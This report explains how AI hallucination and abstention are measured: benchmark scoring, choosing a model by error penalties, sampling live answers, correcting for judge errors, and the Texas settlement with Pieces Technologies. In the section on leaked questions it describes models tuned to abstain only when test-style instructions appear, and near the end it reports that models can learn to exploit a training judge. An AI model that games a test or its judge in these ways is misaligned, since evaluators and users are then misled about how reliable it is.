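- Supplying passages raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%.
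- Without passages, switching on reasoning significantly lowered the rate in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. Many abstentions became claims that the item didn't exist. This result changes if such claims count as abstentions.
- Abstention training raised the rate of a model with 3 billion parameters from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the questions that had answers.

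Models of similar size and knowledge can also abstain at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each correctly described 38.8% of the subjects. Llama abstained on about 31% and was wrong on 30%, while Gemma abstained on fewer than 3% and was wrong on almost 59%.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared three models with accuracies of 30–32%. Among questions about events after their training, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of those it failed to answer correctly, Qwen3-1.7B refused about a third, and Gemma 2 2B was in between. Refusal rates rose with model size, but the models came from three developers, and a difference of about a billion parameters is unlikely to have caused so large a gap.

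### Two sizes from one family

Comparing two sizes of the same model removes many of these differences. OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and tested both without web access. The first two columns of results come from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The last column is calculated from those two, assuming no answer was partly right.

| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
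|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 20B | 6.7% | 91.4% | 98% |
| SimpleQA, 120B | 16.8% | 78.2% | 94% |
| PersonQA, 20B | 15.5% | 53.2% | 63% |
| PersonQA, 120B | 29.8% | 49.1% | 70% |

The larger model gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones on both tests. When it didn't answer correctly, it was slightly less likely than the smaller model to guess rather than abstain on SimpleQA, but more likely to do so on PersonQA, which asks about people. Abstention depended far more on the test than on model size. The smaller model abstained on about 2% of SimpleQA questions and 31% of PersonQA questions, and *KGHaluBench* reported an abstention rate of 56% for it.

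*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), which studies why models answer when they should abstain, reports failure rates for a smaller and a larger model in each of five families. The larger model had the lower rate in four of them. In the Qwen family, the rate was 12.7% for the larger model and 38.0% for the smaller one. The exception was Ministral, where the larger model failed 38.0% of the time and the smaller one 25.2%. If size made no difference, the larger model would do better in at least four of five families 19% of the time.

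### Requests for impossible code

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, found that the effect of size depends on what a model has to recognise. They gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests, nearly all with a built-in flaw. Some asked for something that theory rules out, and others named a software package that doesn't exist. They counted it as a hallucination if a model wrote code that relied on the invented package or claimed to do the impossible. The table shows how often this happened.

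| Type of request | Up to 7B (4 models) | 14–32B (8 models) | 80B and above (5 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible packages and features that don't exist | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

Across all 17 models, only one of 1,547 replies to solvable requests was a wrongful refusal, so the models weren't simply more cautious as they grew. A more likely explanation is that textbooks and papers repeatedly discuss famous impossibility results, while no text lists all the package names that nobody has used. A larger model can learn more of what people have written, but that doesn't show whether an unfamiliar package name is real. Dasu and colleagues therefore recommend checking package names against public registries whatever the model's size.

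Some of the improvement in the table may come from the larger models being newer. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. Comparing models within one family avoids this problem, but the results are mixed. Qwen2.5-Coder hallucinated on 69% of the requests at 7 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion, while the two gpt-oss models both hallucinated on 46%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on 53%.

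### Shrimpton's figures

In a June 2026 post on arrowtsx.dev, Shrimpton argues that very large models hallucinate because of their size. The argument relies on five hallucination rates from the Artificial Analysis test at the time.

| Model | Total parameters | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1–2 trillion (Shrimpton's estimate) | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed | 48% |
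| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1–2 trillion (Shrimpton's estimate) | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 28% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is large and has a high hallucination rate, so a buyer can't rely on size as a safeguard. Showing that size causes the high rate would require comparing models that differ only in size. Only two of the five models have published sizes, and they come from different companies with their own training data, rewards and reasoning settings. In Thakur's experiments, training and reasoning each changed how often models abstained while size stayed the same.

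Shrimpton's own estimates also count against his explanation. They put GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the same range, yet the two models' hallucination rates differ by 50 points. Choosing different models would even reverse the pattern. In the 2025 results, Llama 3.1 405B had one of the lowest hallucination rates, while the much smaller gpt-oss-120b scored poorly because its rate was high.

The post's suggested mechanism is that a model trained on large volumes of factual text learns to always have an answer. Shrimpton calls this proven but cites no study. Even if it is true, the effect would come from the training data and could also occur in a small model.

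Shrimpton's other evidence is a programming request with contradictory requirements. DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned for almost four minutes and wrote code that couldn't work, while GLM-5.2 noticed the problem within 12 seconds. He reports one reply from each model, at a temperature that makes replies vary. If each model failed half the time, this result would occur a quarter of the time.

A different request might also have changed which model did best. In the study by Dasu and colleagues, the request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model only 15%. At least 16 of the 17 models hallucinated on 33 of the requests, and no model did on ten others.

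The marking is also debatable. GLM-5.2's reply began with an offer of "a complete, production-ready implementation", followed by a warning that a literal reading of the requirements would be unsound. Under Dasu's rules, a reply that describes a task as impossible but still includes the code counts as a hallucination. GLM-5.2's reply would pass only if the code openly dropped the requirements that couldn't be met.

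## Selecting a model by its errors as well as its accuracy

Size is a poor guide to how often a model guesses, so buyers have to measure guessing directly. This takes little more work than measuring accuracy. They also have to count wrong answers separately from abstentions and estimate how much harm a wrong answer does.

### A procedure for buyers

Selecting a model this way starts with setting the error penalty, L. For the company chatbot that passed questions to staff, L was 3, which means it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Few buyers can set L that exactly, but a range is often enough. Each model's score falls in a straight line as L rises, so a model that scores highest at both L = 1 and L = 5 also scores highest at every value in between.

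The penalty also depends on whether anyone will catch the mistake. When Jackson and colleagues launched their test, they argued that a model should never make up facts, but a failed attempt at a new software feature can still be useful. A programmer who runs the code will usually see that it doesn't work, but a customer given the wrong refund deadline may not find out until it has passed.

The test questions should come from the intended use. A buyer might draw past enquiries at random and have staff write the correct answers. The sample should keep enquiries that nobody could answer from the information given, because abstaining is the correct response to them.

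When the penalty for errors is high, scores from small tests are unreliable. If a model is wrong on 10% of enquiries, its error rate on a test of 300 will usually fall between about 7% and 13%. At L = 9, that uncertainty alone can shift the score by about 30 points per 100 questions in either direction. Giving every candidate the same questions reduces the problem, because a run of hard questions then affects them all.

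Each candidate model should run with the instructions, search tools and reasoning setting that the finished product will use. More reasoning doesn't always help. In the September 2026 results for the test by Jackson and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at the more expensive "xhigh".

The buyer then marks each reply as correct, wrong or abstained, and calculates the percentage correct minus L times the percentage wrong for several values of L. The results for each question are also worth keeping, because two models with the same error rate may fail on different questions, and one could then check the other.

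### How AA-Omniscience works

A buyer who has no test questions yet can use the AA-Omniscience benchmark to shortlist models. When it launched in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources and remove any that were ambiguous or too easy. All the questions were in English, and many of the sources came from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries.

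The models answer from memory, with no documents or search. The instructions name the topic, ask for only the answer, and say that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. They don't mention a penalty.

Another model grades the replies. Partly correct replies and abstentions add nothing to the net score. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and a reply of 25 counts as partly correct. A reply that says "I am not aware" and then suggests two possible names counts as an abstention, even if one of the names is right.

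At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Those figures give Grok 4 a net score of about 0 and GPT-5 about −10.

The best model also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital or a law firm should therefore look at the results for its own subject before the overall ranking.

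These scores come from unusually hard questions. The team tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure that they were difficult enough. A model will probably make fewer errors on routine questions, and the ranking of the models could change too.

### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the October 2026 revision, v1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. It also uses a different grading model from the original paper's and warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from the first version.

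Most models score lower on v1.1, but Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43 on the old version in September and 46 on the new one in November. This doesn't show that the model improved, because the questions changed. GPT-6 Astra was one point ahead of Fable 5.1 in September, but by November it had dropped out of the top three and Fable 5.1 had not. The other two models in November's top three came out after the September ranking, and the change of questions may explain why Fable 5.1 passed GPT-6 Astra.

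Anyone who collects scores over time has to keep scores from different versions separate. In his online gallery of models, Raschka (2026, *AA Intelligence Index*) does this for a wider index from the same company. He stores old and new totals in separate fields and marks a model "N/A" if it has no score on the new version.

### Claude Fable 5.1 against Gemini 4 Carbon

The scores that Artificial Analysis listed on 1 November 2026 allow a closer comparison of these two models. Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply a hallucination rate of about 69% (22 wrong answers among the 32 questions it didn't answer correctly). Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the percentage correct and w the percentage wrong, then

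c − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − c)

so c is about 58.6 and w about 4.6. The table applies different penalties to both models. All of its figures are arithmetic from rounded scores.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Fable 5.1 (68% right, 22% wrong) | Gemini 4 Carbon (59% right, 5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

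Carbon scores higher once L exceeds about 0.54, which corresponds to a threshold of about 35%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true crossing point could be from about 0.48 to 0.60.

Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who can use an answer that is only 35% likely to be right, such as a researcher who will check every lead. Carbon suits the company chatbot better. At the invented prices of £4 for an abstention and £16 for an error, sending 100 questions of this difficulty straight to staff would cost £400. Using Carbon first would save about £180, while using Fable 5.1 first would save about £8, because its errors would cost almost as much as its correct answers saved.

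Neither model was told the penalty, and both might have behaved differently if they had been. In the experiment by Kalai's group, stating the rule raised all four models' scores at L = 1. If Carbon's score stayed the same, Fable 5.1 would have to withhold, for example, 16 of its 22 wrong answers and only five of its 68 correct ones to match it at L = 3. A buyer who plans to state a threshold in the product's instructions should include it when testing the models.

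Small gaps in the ranking mean little. Artificial Analysis runs the test once per model, because the original team found that ten repeats gave nearly identical net scores. But another 3,000 similar questions could easily move Fable 5.1's score by two or three points, and Fable 5.1 is only two points behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is in second place.

### Why the lowest hallucination rate doesn't win

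Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but did not reach the top three for net score. This is possible because a model can have a very low hallucination rate and still answer far fewer questions correctly than its rivals.

Third place required a net score of 46, so Argon scored at most 46. Given its 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy is 48% or less. At 48%, it would answer about 2% of the questions wrong and leave the other half unanswered or partly answered. Compared with Carbon, it would have over ten fewer correct answers per 100 questions and two or three fewer errors. That tradeoff is worthwhile only when the penalty L is above about 4, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 80%. If Argon's accuracy is below 48%, the penalty would have to be even higher.

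In a more extreme case, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the old version in September, at 1%. It is a very small model, and its net score was far below the highest. A buyer can use the hallucination rate to learn why a model's net score is low, but should not choose a model by that rate alone.

### Passing doubtful questions to a larger model

A buyer can use more than one model. A small, cheap model can answer the questions it is confident about and pass the rest to a larger one. As an invented example, suppose a small model costs 0.1p per question, a large one costs 2p, and a business has 1,000 questions. The small model is confident about 600 of them and gets 570 right. Of the other 400, the small model would get only 130 right, while the large model gets 300 right.

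| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 700 | 300 | £1 |
| Large model alone | 880 | 120 | £20 |
| Small model passes on its 400 least confident questions | 870 | 130 | £9 |
| Small model passes on 400 questions at random | 772 | 228 | £9 |

Passing only the doubtful questions to the large model saves £11 compared with using it for everything, but leads to ten more errors. It is therefore worth doing if an error costs the business less than £1.10. If the small model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the bill is the same but there are 98 more errors (last row).

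An operator with calibrated confidence estimates can decide whether to pass each question to the large model. Doing so is worthwhile when the large model's extra chance of being right, multiplied by the cost of an error, is greater than the price of the call. If an error costs £1 and a call costs 2p, the large model must be more than two percentage points more likely to be right. A low-confidence question may still not be worth passing on, because the large model may also be unlikely to answer it correctly.

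Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems that send hard questions to outside tools, but they did not test this. Published totals aren't enough to check it, because they don't show which questions each model gets right. A large model that makes the same mistakes as the small one adds cost without adding much accuracy. Questions that go to both models also take longer to answer.

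### How a composite index counts errors

Many buyers look first at a composite index, which combines several tests into one number. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reported that GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis in April 2026, although it answered "I don't know" less often than its peers. In the AA-Omniscience results from Jackson and colleagues that month, it ranked first for accuracy, at 57%, but third for net score, at 20. It was therefore wrong on about 37% of the questions.

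That index has included errors in its score since version 4.0. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and added tests including AA-Omniscience. In version 5.0.1, from November 2026, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the total weight, split between accuracy (10%) and 100% minus the hallucination rate (5%).

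Based on the figures above, Fable 5.1 scores 6.8 index points for accuracy and 1.6 for avoiding errors, or 8.4 in total. Carbon scores 5.9 and 4.5, or about 10.3 in total. If the full 15% weight went to accuracy, Fable 5.1 would lead by about 1.4 points instead of trailing by about 2.

Under this formula, a model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero and scores 5 points, more than a model that answers everything and gets 45% right. Answering more questions correctly can also lower the total. Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered an additional 1% of all questions, taken from those it currently skips. Its accuracy would rise to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, to 71%, because its 22 errors would be divided by 31 questions not answered correctly instead of 32. The total would fall slightly, from 8.36 to 8.35. Penalizing the error rate, as the net score does, would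 avoid this because a new correct answer would always raise the score.

Another test in the index is HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Models are told to state their confidence with each answer, but the index counts only whether the answer is right.

### When one hallucination forfeits the task

Some newer tests take away all credit for a serious error. AutomationBench-AA, which tests models on office tasks in simulated business software, gives a model zero for any task in which it breaks even one safety condition.

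Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis reports outside the index, applies a similar rule to legal work. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, supplied 120 private tasks in which an AI agent reads case documents and writes memos, disclosure schedules and similar papers. The first version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), ranked agents by the share of tasks in which they met every item on a checklist. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Harvey's studies then found that hallucinations were a primary factor in lawyers' preferences between drafts. In the new version, an agent therefore scores zero on a task if its work contains a single material hallucination, even if the work meets every item.

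The check uses two judge models. The first lists possible false statements in the agent's work and quotes the evidence. The second re-examines each one and can dismiss it or change its severity. The check covers statements that contradict the case documents, invented content attributed to those documents, and claims about the case that have no basis in them. It does not cover citations of case law and statutes, so an invented precedent, perhaps the best-known legal hallucination, would not trigger the rule.

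The rule encourages abstention only in some cases. An agent that gives up on a task it considers impossible also scores zero, so it loses nothing more by handing in invented work. Leaving out a doubtful fact doesn't help either if the fact is on the checklist, because the main score gives credit only when every item is met. The rule does discourage inventing details that aren't on the checklist. Artificial Analysis also reports scores that allow one or two missed items, where leaving out a doubtful fact can be better than making it up.

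Requiring a model to meet every item also makes the scores very low. On Harvey's benchmark as run by Vals AI, another testing company, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the items but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. A law firm that checks every draft might care more about the share of items met, while one that wants to file drafts unread should care about the share of tasks completed.

AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test with 80 questions, gives a model five tries at each question and awards credit only if all five answers are right. A model that is right 80% of the time on every question would average 80% with ordinary scoring but only 33% on this test.

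### What developers publish

The system cards and model cards that developers release with new models can provide the same figures. OpenAI's card for its two gpt-oss models gives the shares of right and wrong answers on SimpleQA and PersonQA, so a buyer can calculate a score with any penalty for wrong answers. On PersonQA, the larger model's net score was about −19 and the smaller one's about −38.

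OpenAI and Artificial Analysis define "hallucination rate" differently. OpenAI uses the term for the error rate, which is 49% for the larger gpt-oss model on PersonQA. By Artificial Analysis's definition, the model's hallucination rate on the same test is 70%. Someone who compared a figure from a developer's card with one from a leaderboard could easily pick the wrong model. Developers also choose which tests to report and which settings to use, so a card is more useful for ruling out a model than for ranking it against a competitor's model.

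### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

If a test's questions and answers appear in a model's training text, the model can score well by remembering them. This is called contamination. To limit it, Jackson and his colleagues published only 10% of their original questions, and the revised test leaves those out.

Comparing scores on published and private questions can reveal contamination, because a model that had memorised the published set would do better on it. Across 86 models at the launch of v1.1, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the two sets, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This suggests that the public sample represents the rest well. It is weaker evidence against contamination, since the company had removed the old public questions and developers had had little time to train on the new ones. A gap that appeared later would be more informative.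 One or two contaminated models among the 86 could also have little effect on the average.

Tuning to the test is harder to detect because it requires no leaked answers. A developer could train a model to abstain more often when it sees a short factual question and an instruction like the one in AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate on the test would fall, but the model might still guess in ordinary conversation, where nobody has told it that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Moon found that one line of instruction can change abstention by 70 points, so this is a practical concern even if no developer does it deliberately.

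A buyer can check by running the same private questions with and without such an instruction. If the model abstains much less without it, the buyer can add the instruction to the product and test again. Private questions also need replacing from time to time, because once every candidate gets nearly all of them right, too few errors are left to compare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now reach near-top scores within months on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years.

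### Tests without search tools

AA-Omniscience tests memory, but many products let the model search the web or a company's documents. Search could reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that a model searches whenever it would otherwise abstain or give a partial answer, and that the search finds the right answer 80% of the time. Carbon would search on about 37 of 100 questions and get about 88 right. Fable 5.1 would search on about ten and get 76 right, because it would answer 22 wrongly without searching.

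A product that searches before every answer would remove much of this difference, since the model would no longer have to recognise when it needs to look something up. The model would still need stored knowledge to decide what to search for. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools). A model that takes the letters to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

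Supplying documents also changes how models make mistakes. In the Minecraft tests by Thakur's group, documents made correct abstention more than three times as common, while Setiawan's small models often repeated a false statement planted in a passage. A buyer whose product will use search should therefore test models with search on and save the pages each one retrieves. If a model gets a question wrong even though the answer was on a retrieved page, another model may do better. If none of the pages contained the answer, the buyer may need to improve the search first.

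## Estimating the hallucination rate in live use

Requests that arrive after launch don't come with correct answers to check against, unlike past enquiries used to test models, for which a buyer can have staff write the answers in advance. If a customer asks a chatbot whether a boiler bought in 2019 is still under warranty, the operator's records show the question and the chatbot's answer, but not whether the answer was right. Someone has to check enough of these answers separately to estimate the hallucination rate reliably.

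The model's own confidence can't replace this work, because average confidence gives the true error rate only if the model is calibrated on live requests, which the operator also wants to find out.

The operator samples answers, splits the long ones into claims, looks for evidence on each claim, grades the claim and computes an error rate, although OpenAI calls it a hallucination rate.

### Drawing the sample

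The simplest sample gives every answer the same chance of selection, so a conversation with 50 answers is 50 times as likely to appear as a conversation with one. If the operator instead picks conversations at random and takes one answer from each, an answer in a short conversation is more likely to be selected than an answer in a long one. The two methods will give different hallucination rates if models make more mistakes late in a conversation.

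A random sample may also contain too few of the requests that matter most. If 2% of a pharmacy chatbot's requests concern doses, a sample of 1,000 includes only about 20. The operator could instead check 500 dose requests and 500 others, then weight each group's error rate by its share of all requests. If 4% of the dose answers and 1% of the others contain errors, the overall rate is 0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.1%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 2.5%.

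Privacy limits what a developer can sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments, and all traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and the API (through which other companies' software uses the models). They acknowledge that their rates best describe the conversations that remained. A law firm that sends contracts to a model through the API can learn little from these rates and needs its own sample.

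The team also automatically removed identifying details before the analysis. This protects users, but it can make an answer impossible to check, such as a claim about a local councillor's voting record with the councillor's name removed.

### Splitting answers into claims

A long answer may contain a dozen claims, of which one is wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company graded long answers to prompts from two public tests. Its o3 model listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt. Another copy of o3, with a web browser, then marked the claims, in batches of ten, as true, false or unsure.

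Graders can't check some claims without context. They would need the name of the shop to check "It closes at five", for example, so OpenAI supplied the original prompt and answer with each batch. Omissions are harder to deal with. An answer that describes a medicine accurately but leaves out a dangerous interaction would get a perfect score because it contains no false claim.

The estimated error rate can depend more on how the operator counts "unsure" claims than on the number of claims marked false. Suppose a grader marks 20 of 1,000 claims false and 50 unsure. The error rate is 2% if the operator counts the unsure claims as true and 7% if it counts them as false.

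### Finding the evidence

A web search can verify public facts but not a company's leave policy or a patient's history. It can also mislead the grader: if the model took a wrong date from a web page, a judge model may find the same page and mark the date correct. The evidence also has to reflect the facts on the day the model answered, since a price or an office-holder may have changed before the check.

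Some tests can be graded without checking answers against evidence. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) ask models about 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", that they invented by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Any answer that describes one of the remaining items is a hallucination, so the grader only has to decide whether the model abstained. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether an item existed and on 33.4% of questions about what it meant.

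An operator could test its live system, including its instructions and search tools, with questions about invented items. The results would be a useful warning sign, but they wouldn't measure the error rate users experience, because few users ask about things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen also found that the models that abstained most on invented items tended to abstain more on real ones.

### Per claim, per answer or per conversation

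The hallucination rate can change many times over depending on whether it counts claims, answers or conversations. Suppose 100 conversations contain five answers each, each with eight claims, and 80 of the 4,000 claims are wrong. The table compares two ways those errors could be distributed. In the "bunched" column, each affected answer has four errors and each affected conversation has two such answers.

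| | Errors spread out | Errors bunched |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 80 of 4,000 (2%) | 80 of 4,000 (2%) |
| Answers with an error | 80 of 500 (16%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Conversations with an error | 80 of 100 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

A developer could truthfully advertise a hallucination rate of 2% per claim for a product that misinforms people in four conversations out of five, if conversations typically contain many claims. The rate per claim also falls if a model pads its answers. One error among five claims is a rate of 20%, but adding 15 obvious truths reduces it to 5% without helping the user. A rate per answer instead penalises a model for giving longer and more useful answers. Publishing both, with the average number of claims per answer, lets readers see how answer length affects the rates.

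### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers use judge models. Even a fairly good judge can be badly misleading when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a judge that catches 80% of the errors and clears 95% of the correct answers will flag 16 wrong answers and 49 correct ones. Counting the flagged answers would give an error rate of 6.5%, when the true rate is 2%.

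| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The judge reports an error rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true 2%. Three-quarters of the answers it flags are correct.

If d is the share of errors that the judge catches, f is the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags, and e is the true error rate, the reported rate r is

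r = d × e + f × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives the correction:

e = (r − f) / (d − f)

In the example, this is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Measuring d and f requires answers that people have labelled as right or wrong, and it takes many of them because a small error in f changes the corrected rate substantially. If f is really 5% but the operator estimates 4%, the corrected rate comes out at 3.3% instead of 2%. If the operator estimates 6%, it comes out at 0.7%. Estimating f to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 answers that people have confirmed are correct. The operator should draw them from its own traffic, since a judge that is reliable on geography may be poor on tax law.

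Another approach is to have people check some of the answers the judge flagged and some of those it cleared. Suppose the same judge grades 100,000 answers and flags 6,500. People check 500 of the flagged answers and find about 123 errors (24.6%), then check 1,500 of the cleared ones and find about six (0.43%). The estimated hallucination rate is again 2% (6.5% × 24.6% + 93.5% × 0.43%), with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. Checking 2,000 random answers without a judge would have given a margin of about 0.6 points.

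Uncorrected figures also distort comparisons between models. If a new model cuts the true error rate from 2% to 1%, this judge's reported rate falls only from 6.5% to 5.75%, so a 50% reduction looks like one of about 12%.

### How reliable judges are

OpenAI compared its web-connected GPT-5 grader with people who assessed the same claims independently. The grader and the people agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had, so some of the disagreements came from human mistakes.

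The correction formula needs d and f separately, so a single agreement figure can't replace them. An agreement figure can also be misleading. The judge in the table agrees with the truth on 947 of 1,000 answers (94.7%), but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 98%.

Judges do better on easier questions, and deciding whether an answer contains "I don't know" requires much less knowledge than deciding whether a date is right. Jung and Gonen had four people decide whether each of 120 answers was an abstention, and their judge agreed with the others at least as often as any one person did. Moon's judge also nearly always agreed with people about abstentions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that the company's judge for fabricated facts has lower precision, so more of its flags are false alarms. An operator should avoid using a judge that helped train the model, because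 Gao's team found that models can learn to exploit such a judge.

### How many answers to check

For a random sample of n answers with error rate p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a rate of 1% and 1,500 answers, the margin of error is half a percentage point, so the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.5%. Each time the error rate falls tenfold, the operator needs about ten times as many answers to keep the margin at half the rate.

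| True error rate | Margin of error | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±5 points | about 140 |
| 1% | ±0.5 points | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | ±0.05 points | about 15,000 |

Comparing two versions requires checking more answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hallucination rate from 1% to 0.5%, an operator has to check about 4,700 answers from each version.

These figures assume that the checks are independent, but errors in the same answer often occur together. For example, a model that has confused two people with the same name will get several facts wrong at once. If each answer has eight claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, checking 1,500 claims gives only about as much information as checking 480 independent ones.

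Very low rates require a different calculation, since the sample may contain no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an operator who checks n answers and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To claim fewer than one error in 100,000 at that confidence level, the operator needs to check about 300,000 answers and find none wrong. A single error would raise the requirement to about 474,000 answers.

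At five minutes per answer, checking 300,000 answers takes 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of one person's work. A judge could reduce this work, but one that misses 20% of errors would have to check more answers, about 375,000. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them, people would still have nearly 19,000 to check. The operator would also need to know that the judge catches 80% of the rare, severe errors, and there may be very few examples to test it on.

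### One hallucination in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical notes and summarises hospital patients' records. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Texas announced an agreement with the company on 18 September 2024 over allegations that it had misled customers about the software's accuracy. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. The attorney general called these figures "likely inaccurate".

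Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software and that Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the advertised rate applied to whole summaries, fewer than 54 of these would have contained a severe hallucination. If it applied to single claims, and each summary makes 20 of them, as many as 1,080 summaries could have contained one. To demonstrate the per-summary rate by inspection alone, Pieces would have had to check about one in 18 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. Interpreting the rate depends just as much on what "severe" means and whether the company counted errors before or after a clinician corrected the draft.

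The agreement addresses these gaps by requiring Pieces to disclose in its marketing what its figures mean and how it calculated them, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG over Product Safety*. Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figures, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

Pieces paid no money in the settlement and denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it strongly believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the agreement lasts five years but could end after one if the attorney general agrees. No court ruled on whether the figures were right. The case shows that a regulator can use an ordinary consumer protection law to challenge a claim about an AI product's accuracy.

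Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. A general chatbot isn't covered merely because it gets facts wrong. The article doesn't prescribe a metric, a sample size or a margin of error, so a provider could comply by reporting an error rate per claim even if a customer would rather have a rate per document.

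The duty was to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, 2 August 2028.

### OpenAI's measurements on ChatGPT

For the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI measured the error rates of four models on prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations. The models had web browsing switched on, and a judge with web access graded their answers. OpenAI published the results in a chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

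| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

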